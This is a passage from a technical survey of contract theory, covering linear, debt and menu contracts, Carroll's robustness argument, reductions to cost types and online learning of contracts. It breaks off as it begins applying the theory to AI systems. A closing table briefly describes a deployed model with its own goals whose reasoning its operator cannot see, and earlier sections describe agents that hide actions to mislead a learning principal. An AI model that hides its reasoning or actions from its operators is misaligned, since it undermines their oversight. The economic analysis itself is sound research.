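| Normal with negative costs set to 0, and a standard deviation at least 1.77 times the mean | 2/3 | – | 3 |
| Exactly 1 with probability 50%, otherwise uniform between 0 and 2 | 1/2 | 12 | 12 |
| Exactly 1 with probability 90%, otherwise uniform between 0 and 2 | 1/2 | 76 | 76 |

In the last two rows, the guarantee weakens as the principal becomes surer of the cost. A factor of 76 is of little use on its own. When types differ only in their cost of effort, the best linear contract always earns at least 1/n of what the best menu earns, where n is the number of actions, however many types there are. With 10 actions, this general bound guarantees a tenth, which is stronger than the factor of 76.

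The follow-up paper advises against reading the constants too literally. What matters more is that they do not grow with the number of actions.

Even with an optimal menu, the principal can earn less when the agent is more likely to have a low cost of effort. In one example, the best way to motivate an agent with a cost of 1 per unit of effort is to pay it 1 whenever a certain signal occurs. The signal is worthless to the principal, and the intended action produces it half the time. That action takes half a unit of effort, so the agent breaks even, and the principal keeps 1/2 of an expected reward of 1. Now suppose that effort occasionally costs the agent nothing. In that case, the agent takes a much more laborious action that triggers the signal almost every time, and it is paid nearly all of the reward it produces. The principal's expected profit falls below 1/2, and no other menu restores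 it.

In another example, with costs spread uniformly above 1 and only three outcomes, the optimal menu needs about half as many contracts as there are actions.

### Why debt contracts do worse

The follow-up paper proves that debt contracts, which pay the agent max(rⱼ − D, 0), can lose a factor proportional to the number of actions even when the agent's type is uncertain. This happens because the principal collects at most D from any agent, however much that agent produces.

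For example, suppose the agent can idle or take one of N actions. Action i takes 4ⁱ units of effort and produces a certain reward of 2ⁱ, and c is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Agents with very low c can produce far more than typical ones, but they are correspondingly rare.

Under a debt contract, an agent with cost c works only if some action i leaves it with enough to cover its cost of effort, meaning 2ⁱ − D ≥ c × 4ⁱ. The ratio (2ⁱ − D)/4ⁱ is at most 1/(4D), which it reaches when the reward 2ⁱ equals 2D. At most a fraction 1/(4D) of agents therefore work, and each pays the principal at most D, so the profit is at most 1/4 for any D. Raising D takes more from the productive agents but stops the others from working.

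Under a linear contract, the principal takes more from agents who produce more. With a share of one half, the principal earns (N + 2)/12, which is optimal because costs are uniformly distributed and the type with the highest cost exerts no effort.

| Actions besides idling | Best linear contract | Best debt contract |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 8.5 | 0.25 |

A contract that pays for only one outcome also earns at most 1/4 here, and the follow-up paper proves a similar loss for such contracts in general.

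This is compatible with Gottlieb and Moreira's result that a single debt contract can be optimal. Their result assumes that every change of action shifts the outcome probabilities in the same proportions, whereas here each action leads to a different outcome.

### Carroll's worst-case argument

The best-known argument for linear contracts, in Carroll's *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015), starts from a different kind of uncertainty. The principal knows some of the agent's actions but suspects there are others. It doesn't know what these are or how likely they are, so it judges a contract by the lowest expected profit it could earn, whatever other actions the agent has.

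A linear contract protects the principal because the principal's earnings rise in proportion to the agent's pay. Suppose the agent gets a third of the reward, and one of its known actions would give it 400 after costs. Any unknown action it prefers must give it at least 400 after costs, so the expected payment is at least 400. The principal keeps twice what the agent is paid, so it is guaranteed at least 800 in expectation.

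In general, if a known action has expected reward R and cost c, a share α guarantees the principal

(1 − α)R − c(1 − α)/α.

The best share is √(c/R), which guarantees the principal (√R − √c)². The principal computes this guarantee for each known action and uses the action with the highest one. In the original three-action example, action 2 (R = 4, c = 1) guarantees 1 and action 3 (R = 6, c = 2) guarantees about 1.07, so the principal offers a share of about 0.58.

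In that example, the contract (0, 0, 3) was optimal when the principal knew every action. It earned the principal 3.5 and left the agent 0.5 after costs. If the agent also has a free action that produces the reward of 7 with probability slightly above 1/6 and nothing otherwise, the agent will prefer that action, and the principal's profit drops to about 0.67. If no such action exists, the robust linear contract earns about 2.5, so the principal gives up about 1 in profit to raise its guarantee from 0.67 to 1.07.

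Carroll proves that no other single contract has a better guarantee than the best linear one. All the principal knows about the agent's behaviour is a lower bound on the agent's expected payoff. To turn this into a bound on its own profit, it needs an inequality of the form

rⱼ − pⱼ ≥ κ + λpⱼ for every outcome j,

with λ > 0. Any contract with a positive guarantee satisfies some inequality of this kind, and the guarantee comes from it. The principal can raise the payments until the inequality becomes an equality, which makes the contract a fixed payment plus a share of the reward. The agent is at least as well off as before, so the guarantee doesn't fall. Removing the fixed payment then leaves the agent's incentives unchanged and saves the principal money.

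A menu of fixed contracts doesn't improve the principal's guarantee, although the agent's set of actions is in effect a hidden type. However, *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) shows that the principal can strictly improve its guarantee by randomizing over linear contracts whenever the best linear contract has a positive share.

Carroll quotes Holmström and Milgrom, who wrote in 1987 that linear contracts were probably popular because they are robust. They suspected that this point "cannot be made effectively in any traditional Bayesian model", where the principal assigns a probability to everything it doesn't know. The follow-up paper by Alon, Dütting, Li and Talgam-Cohen makes a case for linear contracts in such a model.

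The two arguments suit different principals. Carroll's needs no probabilities, but the guarantee may be far below what the principal would normally earn, and it matters only if the principal takes seriously almost any action the agent might have. The Bayesian argument compares average profits, which is what most principals care about, but it assumes that the principal knows every action and that types differ only in their cost of effort. It also usually shows that linear contracts are good, not that they are optimal.

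The optimal share can also differ between this model and Carroll's. If the cost of effort is uniformly distributed across types, starting at zero, and the costliest type makes no effort at a share of one half, then one half is optimal whatever the actions are. Carroll's share depends on the cost and reward of a known action, and is close to 1 when the cost uses up most of the reward.

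## Turning general types into cost types

Since auction problems are often easy when each bidder's type is a single number, Alon and colleagues hoped the same would be true of contracts. Their algorithm is fast only when there are few actions, and they left the general case open. Castiglioni and colleagues settled it in 2024 with a reduction that rewrites any contract problem as one in which types differ only in their cost per unit of effort (cost types). A fast algorithm for cost types would therefore yield one for every contract problem.

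### A smaller problem with the same idea

All cost types share one list of actions, so the reduction has to make each type behave as if it had its own list. Castiglioni and colleagues first do this in a smaller problem, which also shows how much a menu can improve on a single contract when types differ only in cost.

The problem has N types and n = 2N + 1 actions, consisting of idling and two actions for each i from 1 to N. Let B = 2^(2n²). Type i's cost per unit of effort is B^i, so effort is B times as costly for each type as for the one before it. Success is worth 1 to the principal, and each type also has a signal that is worth nothing to the principal.

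| | Effort | Chance of success | Chance of signal i | Chance of each other signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main action i | (1 − 2^(−in))/B^(2i) | 1/B^i | 1/B^i | 0 |
| Decoy i | 1/B^(2i) | 1/B^i | 1/B^i | 1/B^i |

Type i's expected reward from either of these actions is 1/B^i. The decoy costs it that much and the main action slightly less, so only the main action creates welfare. Lower-numbered actions succeed more often, but they cost type i far more than they produce. Higher-numbered actions cost it almost nothing, but they succeed at most 1/B as often as its own. Types with higher costs create much less welfare but are correspondingly more common, so every type contributes the same amount to average welfare, which we call one unit.

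A menu can offer type i a contract that pays 1 − 2^(−in−1) for signal i and nothing for other signals. This payment covers the cost of the main action and splits its welfare equally between the principal and the agent. The decoy would bring the same expected payment at a higher cost. Under another type's contract, type i could use its decoy to produce the paid signal, but the payment wouldn't cover the cost. Actions with other numbers cost too much or pay too rarely to be worth taking. The principal therefore earns half a unit from each type, or N/2 in all.

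A single contract earns at most 3 units, however many types there are. The case n = 7 shows why. If we multiply type i's costs and rewards by B^i, each main action has an expected reward of 1 and costs types 1, 2 and 3

1 − 1/128, 1 − 1/16,384 and 1 − 1/2,097,152.

To keep half of type 1's welfare, the principal can pay at most 1 − 1/256 for success. This is too little for type 2, so the principal must add at least 0.0038 for signal 2. But type 3's decoy also produces signal 2 and costs only 0.0000005 more than its main action, so type 3 takes the decoy and the principal can't make a profit on it.

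By the same reasoning, no single contract can earn more than 2^(−n/2) units from three types at once. Two types can bring in at most one unit each, and the rest add less than one unit between them. The menu therefore earns at least N/6 = (n − 1)/12 times as much as any single contract. Castiglioni and colleagues state this bound more simply as n/24.

The gap can't grow faster than this, because for cost types the best linear contract, which is itself a single contract, earns at least 1/n of what the best menu earns. The largest possible gap is therefore Θ(n), or between two fixed multiples of n, regardless of the number of types. The construction needs 121 actions to guarantee a tenfold advantage.

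### Copying a general problem

The reduction applies the same scaling to any problem with T types, n actions and m outcomes whose rewards and costs all lie between 0 and 1. It needs a large number B and a small positive number ε.

1. Each pair of a type t and an action i becomes an action of its own. It leads to outcome j with probability qᵗᵢⱼ/B^t, and otherwise to a new outcome that is worth nothing. It takes (cᵗᵢ + ε)/B^(2t) units of effort.
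2. Type t gets a cost per unit of effort of B^t and becomes B^t times as common, relative to the other types, as it was before.
3. The reduction adds an idle action, which takes no effort and always leads to the new outcome. It also adds an extra type for which effort is so costly that it always idles.

The new problem has T + 1 types, Tn + 1 actions and m + 1 outcomes. For example, a problem with 20 types, three actions and three outcomes becomes one with 21 types, 61 actions and four outcomes. Its numbers are enormous, but B^T has only about T times as many digits as B, so a computer can construct the problem in polynomial time.

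The table shows what happens, with two types and B = 1,000, to an action that originally cost c and produced some outcome with probability q. The table leaves out ε.

| | Action made for type 1 | Action made for type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the outcome | q/1,000 | q/1,000,000 |
| Cost to type 1 | c/1,000 | c/1,000,000,000 |
| Cost to type 2 | c | c/1,000,000 |

If each type uses its own actions, the reduction divides both costs and probabilities by 1,000 for type 1 and by 1,000,000 for type 2, so neither type's incentives change. Type 2 also becomes 1,000 times more common relative to type 1, so the two types keep their relative weight in the principal's average profit.

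Type 2 has little reason to use type 1's actions, because it would incur the full cost c for a thousandth of the original chance of being paid. The ε ensures that this holds even for actions that were originally free. Type 1 could use type 2's actions at almost no cost, but they would bring it a payment only a thousandth as often as its own actions do.

The extra type keeps the principal from using the new outcome, which has no counterpart in the original problem and occurs almost every time, whatever the agent does. In the example, the extra type makes up all but about a billionth of the population. Any payment for the new outcome would go almost entirely to agents who produce nothing, so the principal can afford only a negligible one.

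### Converting a solution back

Suppose an algorithm has found a good menu for the new problem. To get a menu for the original problem, the principal first removes the payments for the new outcome. Types that were using their own actions keep their contracts and actions.

Other types may have taken actions made for a different type. No type takes an action made for a lower-cost type, because the payment needed would be so large that the principal would lose money overall. But a lower-cost type may take an action made for a higher-cost one. For example, suppose types 1 and 2 each have one useful action with an expected reward of 1/2, but type 1's costs 1 and type 2's is free. In the original problem, the principal can't earn anything from type 1. In the new problem, type 1 is the lower-cost type and will take type 2's action for a tiny payment, but it then succeeds only a thousandth as often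 as it would with its own. The principal gains at most 0.0005 from this in the original scale, so it loses very little by ignoring profits from types that take another type's action.

The principal still has to deal with the stray types, so it gives each one its favourite contract from the menu. The type then earns at most 3ε after costs, because a type that could have gained more from its own actions would not have strayed. If the type's best action would lose the principal money, the principal asks it to idle instead. Some types can now gain up to 3ε by disobeying. To prevent this, the principal mixes a small share of the reward into every contract, as it did when it shortened menus.

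If the menu for the new problem earned a share β of the optimum there, the converted menu earns at least

β × OPT − 21ε/4 − 4√ε,

where OPT is the best profit in the original problem. With ε equal to one in a million, the loss is about 0.004.

OPT is the value of a linear program built from the numbers in the problem, so unless it is zero, it is at least 2^(−s), where s is polynomial in the number of digits needed to write the problem down. The principal can therefore choose ε small enough that this loss is at most a share ξ of OPT, and the running time grows only with log(1/ξ). An algorithm that guarantees 50% of the optimum for cost types can thus be used to guarantee 49.9% for general types.

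An exactly optimal menu for the new problem yields an exactly optimal menu for the original. If ξ is small enough, the converted menu must induce an optimal assignment of actions to types, and solving the linear program for that assignment gives the best menu. All of this also works for single contracts.

The reduction also preserves the ratio between the best menu and the best single contract, apart from the small loss. Applying it to the three-type problem of Guruganesh and colleagues gives another example with cost types where this ratio is of order n.

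### Which results carry over

Every hardness result about guaranteeing a share of the optimum now applies to cost types. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best single contract within a factor of T^(1−δ) for any δ > 0, or the best menu within any constant factor. Linear contracts still guarantee a factor of n for cost types, but the reduction produces problems with more actions than types, so this guarantee is weaker than the factors the hardness results rule out.

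The results hold even for a regular distribution, in which the virtual cost φ rises from each type to the next. In an auction, regularity makes Myerson's method especially simple. The hard problems behind both results have equally likely types, and after the reduction, type t's cost and frequency are both proportional to B^t. All the lower-cost types together are then only about 1/B as common as type t, so they add very little in information rents, and φ is barely higher than the cost and rises with it. So when Myerson's method fails for a regular distribution, no other fast method can replace it in general unless P equals NP.

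Researchers in auction design believe that their field has no comparable reduction. The difference comes from the hidden action in contract problems. If the principal could see the agent's action, an agent that claimed to be another type would have to take that type's action, and Myerson's method would find the best menu in polynomial time, even for the problems that the reduction produces. When the action is hidden, every type can choose from all Tn + 1 actions under every contract, which is enough freedom to reproduce a problem with arbitrary types.

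This is consistent with Alon and colleagues' algorithm being fast for any fixed number of actions, because the reduction multiplies the number of actions by the number of types. A general problem with five actions and 100 types, which can already be hard, becomes a cost-type problem with 501 actions and 101 types. The algorithm would have to test more than 10^100 rules.

Cost types remain easier in that a best randomized menu always exists, as Castiglioni and colleagues prove, while for general types it may not. The cost of effort is negligible next to a huge, rare payment, so every type would take whichever action has the highest expected payment. Since all types share the same outcome probabilities, they value the rare payment equally, and the principal loses nothing by paying that value as a fixed amount instead. In the earlier example without an optimum, the rare payment was useful only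 because one type could produce the rewarded outcome and another could not.

### Allowing a fixed loss

The reduction preserves the share of the optimal profit that a menu earns, but not the amount it loses. With 20 equally likely types and ε equal to one in a million, the reduction multiplies the principal's profits by less than 10^(−320). An algorithm that is allowed to lose 0.01 could therefore offer no payments in the new problem and still meet its guarantee. The resulting menu would be useless in the original problem, because a loss of 0.01 in the new problem corresponds to a loss of more than 10^318 in the original.

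The hardness results for cost types therefore leave open whether a principal can get within a fixed amount of the optimum. In *Single-dimensional Contract Design*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli (2025) prove that this is possible by giving an additive PTAS for single contracts. The algorithm relies on agents with similar costs of effort having similar incentives. The result assumes that rewards, efforts and costs per unit of effort lie between 0 and 1, and it allows infinitely many types.

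1. The principal divides the range of costs per unit of effort into buckets of width w and treats everyone in a bucket as having the cost at its midpoint.
2. It finds the best contract for these few types by trying every assignment of actions to types.
3. It mixes a share √w of the reward into this contract.

Within a bucket, types differ by at most w in their cost per unit of effort, and no action takes more than one unit. An action that is best for one type in the bucket is therefore within w of the best for all the others. As with shortened menus, mixing in the reward makes up for this difference, at a loss of at most 2√w. This loss arises once in applying the contract to the real types and again in comparing the best profit in the simplified problem with the true optimum, so the total loss is at most 4√w.

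This bound requires 1,600 buckets for a permitted loss of 0.1. With 10 actions, the principal would have to solve up to 10^1600 linear programs, so the algorithm matters mainly in theory. But the number of buckets is constant for any fixed accuracy, so the running time is polynomial in the number of actions and outcomes.

With general types, the principal can't group agents this way, because types may have nothing in common. In the dominating-set problems, every polynomial-time algorithm loses at least a fixed amount on some instances, unless P equals NP. If a reduction from general types to cost types preserved additive losses, the algorithm of Bernasconi and colleagues could be used to lose less than that amount. So no such reduction exists unless P equals NP. Castiglioni and colleagues' reduction is compatible with an additive PTAS because the profits in it are exponentially small.

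### Why the running time can't be much better

Bernasconi and colleagues also prove that the problem with cost types has no additive FPTAS unless P equals NP. Their proof needs instances in which profits shrink only polynomially, because an FPTAS can't distinguish exponentially small differences in polynomial time. But this milder scaling makes it harder to keep each type on its own actions.

The solution is a list of actions in which action j brings a payment of 1 with probability 1/(2j) and takes 1/(4j²) units of effort. Type i has a cost of i per unit of effort. The table shows each type's expected payment minus cost.

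| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | **0.25** | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Type 2 | 0 | **0.125** | 0.11 |
| Type 3 | −0.25 | 0.06 | **0.08** |

Each type prefers the action with its own number. The margins get smaller for higher types, but only polynomially.

The proof uses this list to encode the set cover problem. For example, an agency may want to hire as few translators as possible who together speak N languages. In the contract problem, each language is a type and each translator has a worthless signal. For every language a translator speaks, an action with that language's number can produce the translator's signal as well as a valuable outcome. Paying for a signal corresponds to hiring that translator.

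If the hired translators cover every language, each type has a paid action with the same number as the type. If a language is missing, its type must take an action meant for another language or one that brings the principal no profit. Another type, whose effort is free, has a small chance of producing each translator's signal, so every additional hire costs the principal a little. The probabilities are set so that covering a missing language is always worth the cost of one more hire. The maximum profit therefore determines the smallest number of translators that cover every language, which is NP-hard to find.

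With M available, needing one more translator lowers the best profit by about 1/(N^15 × M). An additive FPTAS could detect this difference in polynomial time, but the additive PTAS can't because the number of linear programs it solves grows exponentially with the number of buckets.

Bernasconi and colleagues expect their PTAS to extend to menus of fixed contracts. They leave open whether menus for cost types have an additive FPTAS.

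## Learning a contract when the mix of types is unknown

The algorithms described so far require the proportion of each type as an input. A platform that hires thousands of freelancers may not know these proportions, but it can try different contracts and observe the results. Each trial can cost money, because a bad contract overpays some agents or gets little work out of them.

In the usual model, the principal hires one agent in each of S rounds. (Papers on learning usually write T for the number of rounds, but here T is the number of types.)

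Each agent is new, with a type drawn from a fixed distribution that the principal doesn't know. The principal posts a contract and, as before, sees only the outcome.

All rewards and payments lie between 0 and 1. The principal's regret is

S × OPT − its expected total profit,

where OPT is the expected profit per round of the best single contract. A regret of S^(2/3), for example, comes to 10,000 over a million rounds, or 0.01 per round. If regret grows more slowly than S, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

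Sample complexity instead measures how many observations the principal needs in order to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a contract within ε of the best. It does not count what the principal loses while learning.

### Why profit jumps

In the first three-action example, the contract (0, 0, 3) was optimal and earned 3.5. If the principal pays 2.99 instead of 3 for the best outcome, the agent switches to action 2 and the profit drops to about 2.5. Paying 0.01 for the middle outcome has the same effect, so the principal can't protect itself simply by paying a little more.

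Standard methods for learning by trial and error assume that similar choices bring similar results, so testing a grid of choices is enough. With contracts, the grid point nearest to the best contract may bring a much worse result, because results can jump between the two.

Zhu, Bates and colleagues (2022) show in *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* that profit can't drop sharply when the principal moves a contract slightly towards its own rewards. In the example, mixing 99% of the contract with 1% of the rewards gives (0, 0.01, 3.04). The agent still takes action 3, and the profit falls only to 3.465.

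### Paying crowdworkers

The problem first arose in crowdsourcing markets such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where a requester can pay bonuses for good work. *Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets* (Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan, 2014) treats each possible contract as an arm of a slot machine with an unknown average payout.

They assume that payments never fall as quality rises, and that for any two effort levels, one is more likely than the other to meet every standard of quality. Larger bonuses then raise both the expected value of the work and the expected payment. The requester can therefore bound the profit from every contract in a region by testing only the least and most generous ones. Suppose the work is worth 0.50 under the least generous contract and 0.60 under the most generous, with expected payments of 0.10 and 0.15. Every contract in between must then earn the requester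 between 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35 and 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50.

The algorithm repeatedly chooses the region of contracts that could yield the highest profit. It splits a region when the range of possible profits within it becomes wide compared with the sampling error, so it examines only promising regions closely. Its regret is of order S^((d+1)/(d+2)) log S, where d measures how many regions contain nearly optimal contracts.

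The number of types doesn't appear in this bound, because the requester needs to know only each contract's average profit, regardless of which types produced it. But the guarantee is only relative to a chosen set of candidate contracts, such as those that pay in whole cents. Ho and colleagues couldn't bound in general how much better a contract outside the set might be.

### Contracts with any payments

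Zhu and colleagues removed these restrictions by building a grid along lines that lead to the principal's rewards, the direction in which profit can't drop sharply. Their method's regret is of order √m × S^(1−1/(2m+1)), ignoring logarithmic factors. They also proved a lower bound of order S^(1−1/(m+2)), which implies that the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

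Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*, found two problems with the lower bound. Its proof leaves the outcome in which nothing happens out of the count, so the exponent should be 1 − 1/(m+1) if m covers all outcomes. With more than two outcomes, the proof also overlooks that an agent's losses from different payments add up, while the cost reduction meant to offset them occurs only once. Ai and colleagues repaired the proof and found an algorithm that matches it. For any fixed number of outcomes m ≥ 2, the best achievable regret is of order

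S^(m/(m+1)),

again ignoring logarithms.

In the repaired lower bound, contracts in one small region of possible payments earn about ε more than the rest, and the principal doesn't know which of about (1/ε)^(m−1) regions it is. The principal has to try a region about 1/ε² times to tell this difference from chance, so it needs about (1/ε)^(m+1) rounds in total. The construction has only one type, so the difficulty comes from not knowing the agent's actions rather than from the mix of types.

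The agent's choice depends only on differences between payments, so the matching algorithm has only m − 1 numbers to learn. With two outcomes, the only number is the bonus x for success. Let Q(x) be the probability of success at bonus x, so that Q(x) never falls as x rises. The algorithm labels each contract with z = x + Q(x). If Q jumps from 0.5 to 0.8 at a bonus of 0.4, the label jumps from 0.9 to 1.2. Contracts on opposite sides of a jump therefore have labels that differ by at least the size of the jump, and contracts with similar labels earn similar profits.

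The principal doesn't know Q, so it can't compute the labels directly. Instead, it picks a grid of target labels and runs a separate search for each one. After each trial, the search adds the bonus to the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). It raises the bonus if the sum is below the target and lowers the bonus if the sum is above, in steps that shrink over time. The algorithm gives more rounds to the searches with the best profits so far.

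The result implies that reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes about 1,000 rounds with pass or fail grades and about a million with five grades, ignoring constants. Finer grades may still be worthwhile, since they can make the best contract more profitable.

Extra assumptions can remove the exponential growth. Bernasconi and colleagues cite a regret bound of order mⁿ × S^(4/5), which is polynomial in the number of outcomes m if the number of actions n is fixed. *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* (2024) shows that a polynomial number of samples is enough when all agents are identical and effort has diminishing returns.

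### Learning a single share

Linear contracts avoid the problem because the principal has to learn only one number, the agent's share of the reward, and setting it slightly too high does little harm. A higher share never reduces the expected reward, so exceeding the best share by w lowers the principal's expected payoff by at most w per round.

Suppose a principal wants to be 95% sure of finding a share that earns within 0.1 of the best one. It can allow a loss of 0.05 from the gaps in its grid and another 0.05 from sampling error.

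1. It tests the shares 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95. One of these 20 shares is at most 0.05 above the best share.
2. It estimates the profit at each share to within 0.025. The share with the highest estimate then earns at most 0.05 less than the best share on the grid.
3. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, N trials of one share miss by more than 0.025 with probability at most 2 × exp(−2N × 0.025²). For all 20 estimates to be accurate with 95% probability, it is enough that this is at most 0.05/20, which requires 5,348 trials.

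The total is 20 × 5,348, or about 107,000 rounds. An accuracy of 0.01 requires 200 shares and about 720,000 trials of each, or about 144 million rounds. The number of rounds grows like 1/ε³, up to a logarithmic factor, because the grid needs about 1/ε shares and each share needs about 1/ε² trials.

A principal that cares about its profit during the tests shouldn't try every share equally often. Zhu and colleagues use UCB (upper confidence bound), which always picks the share whose profit could plausibly be highest given the results so far, and so soon stops using bad shares. Over S rounds with a grid spacing of w, the regret is roughly wS from the gaps plus √(S/w) from the trials. For a million rounds, a spacing of 0.01 makes both terms about 10,000. Balancing the terms in this way gives a regret of order S^(2/3) for any number of outcomes or actions, and no algorithm can improve on that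 rate in general. *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, a 2026 paper, uses UCB on a grid of shares in an experiment where the principal pays a previously trained agent.

If there are only a few types, profit has few jumps, so the principal can learn faster. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) cites a regret of order √(nTS) for linear contracts when n is small relative to S.

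### Learning from a sample of types

Sometimes the principal can study a sample of agents before setting a contract. *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the principal learns each sampled agent's costs and outcome probabilities. The principal can then calculate how these agents would respond to any contract and choose the one that would have earned it the most.

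The chosen contract may fit chance features of the sample. This risk depends on how flexible the class of contracts is, which the pseudo-dimension measures. Take k types and set a profit target for each. The class can fit any pattern in those types if, for every subset of them, some contract in the class meets the targets for only that subset. The pseudo-dimension is the largest k for which some choice of types and targets satisfies this condition.

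The pseudo-dimension is small for linear contracts. With 10 actions, a type's profit, plotted against the share, has at most 10 falling pieces and nine jumps. Each piece crosses the target at most once, so the pattern can change at no more than 19 points per type, and k types allow at most 19k + 1 patterns. Eight types would need 256 patterns but allow at most 153, so the pseudo-dimension is at most 7. In general, it is of order log n for linear contracts and about m log n for contracts with any payments.

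Getting within ε of the best contract requires a sample size of order 1/ε² for linear contracts and about m/ε² for contracts with payments between 0 and 1, ignoring logarithms. Without a cap on payments, no finite sample is enough. For example, if one agent in 10,000 can produce a certain outcome for free, a payment of 5,000 for that outcome costs the principal an extra 0.5 per agent on average, but a sample of 100 will probably not include such an agent.

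Høgsgaard (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts*, proved that a sample of order log(1/δ)/ε² is both sufficient and necessary for linear contracts, however many actions and outcomes there are. The same sample gives accurate profit estimates for every share at once. The theorem's explicit constant is large and gives a sample size of about 3 million types for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, but the same calculation as for the grid of 20 shares shows that 5,348 are enough. The principal needs a twentieth as many agents as before because it can use each sampled type to evaluate all 20 shares.

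The difference is much larger for general contracts. Dütting and colleagues show that if the principal learned each agent's type after the round, its regret would be of order √(mS). The table gives the number of rounds after which average regret falls to 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Outcomes | Any payments, principal sees only outcomes | Linear contract, principal sees only outcomes | Any payments, principal also learns types |
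|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 5 | 1 million | 1,000 | 500 |
| 10 | 100 billion | 1,000 | 1,000 |

These figures show only how the numbers grow. In the grid calculation, the constants and the logarithm increased the figure from 1,000 to 107,000. Still, the comparison shows that learning what every action does from outcomes alone takes many more observations than learning how common each type is.

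Menus need more data than single contracts, because their pseudo-dimension grows in proportion to the number of contracts they contain.

### When only the cost of effort is unknown

If types differ only in their cost per unit of effort, and the principal already knows the effort each action takes and the outcomes it leads to, the principal only has to learn the distribution of costs. Bernasconi and colleagues, who gave the additive PTAS for this model, also show how to learn a contract for it.

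As before, they divide the range of costs into narrow buckets. For any contract, the principal can calculate what it would earn from an agent in each bucket. The contract's average profit is the sum of these amounts, weighted by the unknown share of agents in each bucket. These shares are the same for every contract, so a trial of one contract provides evidence about all the others. The principal therefore has to learn only one number per bucket, even though it can choose from a huge number of contracts.

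The method treats all agents in a bucket alike, which is wrong for buckets that contain a cost at which agents switch actions. With n actions, a contract has at most n − 1 such costs. Bernasconi and colleagues assume that no narrow range of costs contains a large share of the agents, so these errors stay small. If 90% of agents had exactly the same cost, a slight error about where they switch could greatly change the predicted profit.

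With about √S buckets, the regret is of order S^(3/4) times a polynomial in n and m. Finding a contract within ε of the best takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples, again times a polynomial. But the computation can take exponential time, and under standard assumptions no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve such regret in general.

Poiani and colleagues get a better rate without the assumption about the distribution when the agent can only work or shirk. Whether an agent works depends only on the pay gap λ, the amount by which working raises its expected payment. The principal can calculate the cheapest contract that creates each gap, so it again has only one number to learn.

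Poiani and colleagues space the grid of pay gaps so that each step raises the expected payment by the same amount. Spacing the gaps evenly would not work, because some are expensive to create. If working raises the chance of success only from 0.5 to 0.6, widening the gap by 0.01 requires the principal to raise the bonus by 0.1, which adds 0.06 to a worker's expected payment. The regret is of order S^(2/3) for any number of outcomes, even if an adversary picks the sequence of types, and no algorithm can achieve a better rate.

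If the same type arrives in every round, the best rate improves to √S, up to logarithmic factors. The principal offers a contract that would induce only types up to a certain cost to work, then watches the outcomes until it can tell whether the agent is working. Each test halves the range of possible costs, so ten tests narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. The principal then uses the best contract for its estimate, with a small share of the reward mixed in to allow for the remaining error.

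### Agents who expect to be learned from

These tests work only if the agent does what is best for it in the current round. This assumption is reasonable when each agent appears once, since its choices affect only what the principal offers to others. An agent that expects to be hired again may turn down work now to get better pay later.

In the example where success is worth 10 and effort costs the agent 2 or 5, suppose the principal keeps hiring the same agent and offers 3 for success in the first round. If the agent works, the principal concludes that its cost is 2 and pays 2 from then on. Otherwise, the principal pays 5. A low-cost agent gains 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards if it works, but nothing in the first round and 3 in every later round if it refuses.

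Let γ be the present value to the agent of earning 1 in the next round. Refusing is then worth 3γ/(1 − γ), which is more than 1 when γ exceeds 1/4. So unless the agent is very impatient, it will refuse whatever its cost, and the principal will learn nothing.

The principal can make refusal more expensive by committing to repeat the test for k rounds before raising the price. Refusing then pays only if γᵏ is greater than 1/4. Three rounds are enough to deter an agent with γ = 0.5, but an agent with γ = 0.9 requires 14, and no test is long enough for one that values future earnings as much as current ones. A longer test also costs the principal more if the agent's cost really is 5, because the agent won't work during the test. *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* gives a method with a regret of about √S when the principal faces the same agent repeatedly and the agent discounts the future.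 *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (2024) shows that the principal can manipulate an agent that follows a learning algorithm instead of planning ahead.

An agent can also mislead the principal about which actions it can take. *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (2026) studies an agent that chooses which actions to reveal to a learning principal who doesn't suspect manipulation. The first three-action example shows how an agent could gain. Shares of 1/4 and 1/2 both earned the principal 3. If the principal offers 1/4, the agent takes action 2 and only breaks even. If the agent hides action 2, the principal believes it must induce action 3 and offers 1/3. The agent then takes action 2 anyway and gains 1/3, while the principal's profit falls to about 2.67.

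When agents look ahead, ordinary regret is also a poor measure of the principal's performance, because a different rule for setting contracts would have led the agents to behave differently in earlier rounds. *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents* (2024) therefore uses policy regret, which accounts for these reactions. In its model, a principal chooses one of several agents in each round, much as an investor chooses among fund managers, and the agents consider how their work now affects their chances of being chosen later.

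## Paying for work done by AI systems

In contract theory, an agent is anything that values payment and chooses among actions, each with a cost and a probability for each outcome, so it doesn't have to be a person. Researchers have begun to apply the theory to AI systems, but their papers use the word "agent" for three different things.

| Agent | Action | Type | Outcome | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
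| A firm that sells a model's output | which model it runs, and for how long | what each model costs the firm | the score that an evaluator gives the output | money |
| An algorithm that learns from payments | the move it makes at each step | its skill, or its beliefs about its surroundings | what happens after the move | a number added to the reward it learns to maximise |
| A deployed model with dispositions of its own | what it does on a task, including reasoning its operator can't see | its goals and abilities | what the operator observes | unclear |

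The differences in the last column matter most. A firm wants money, and a learning algorithm responds to payments because its designers built it to, but it is not obvious what payment would motivate a deployed model.

### Firms that sell a model's output

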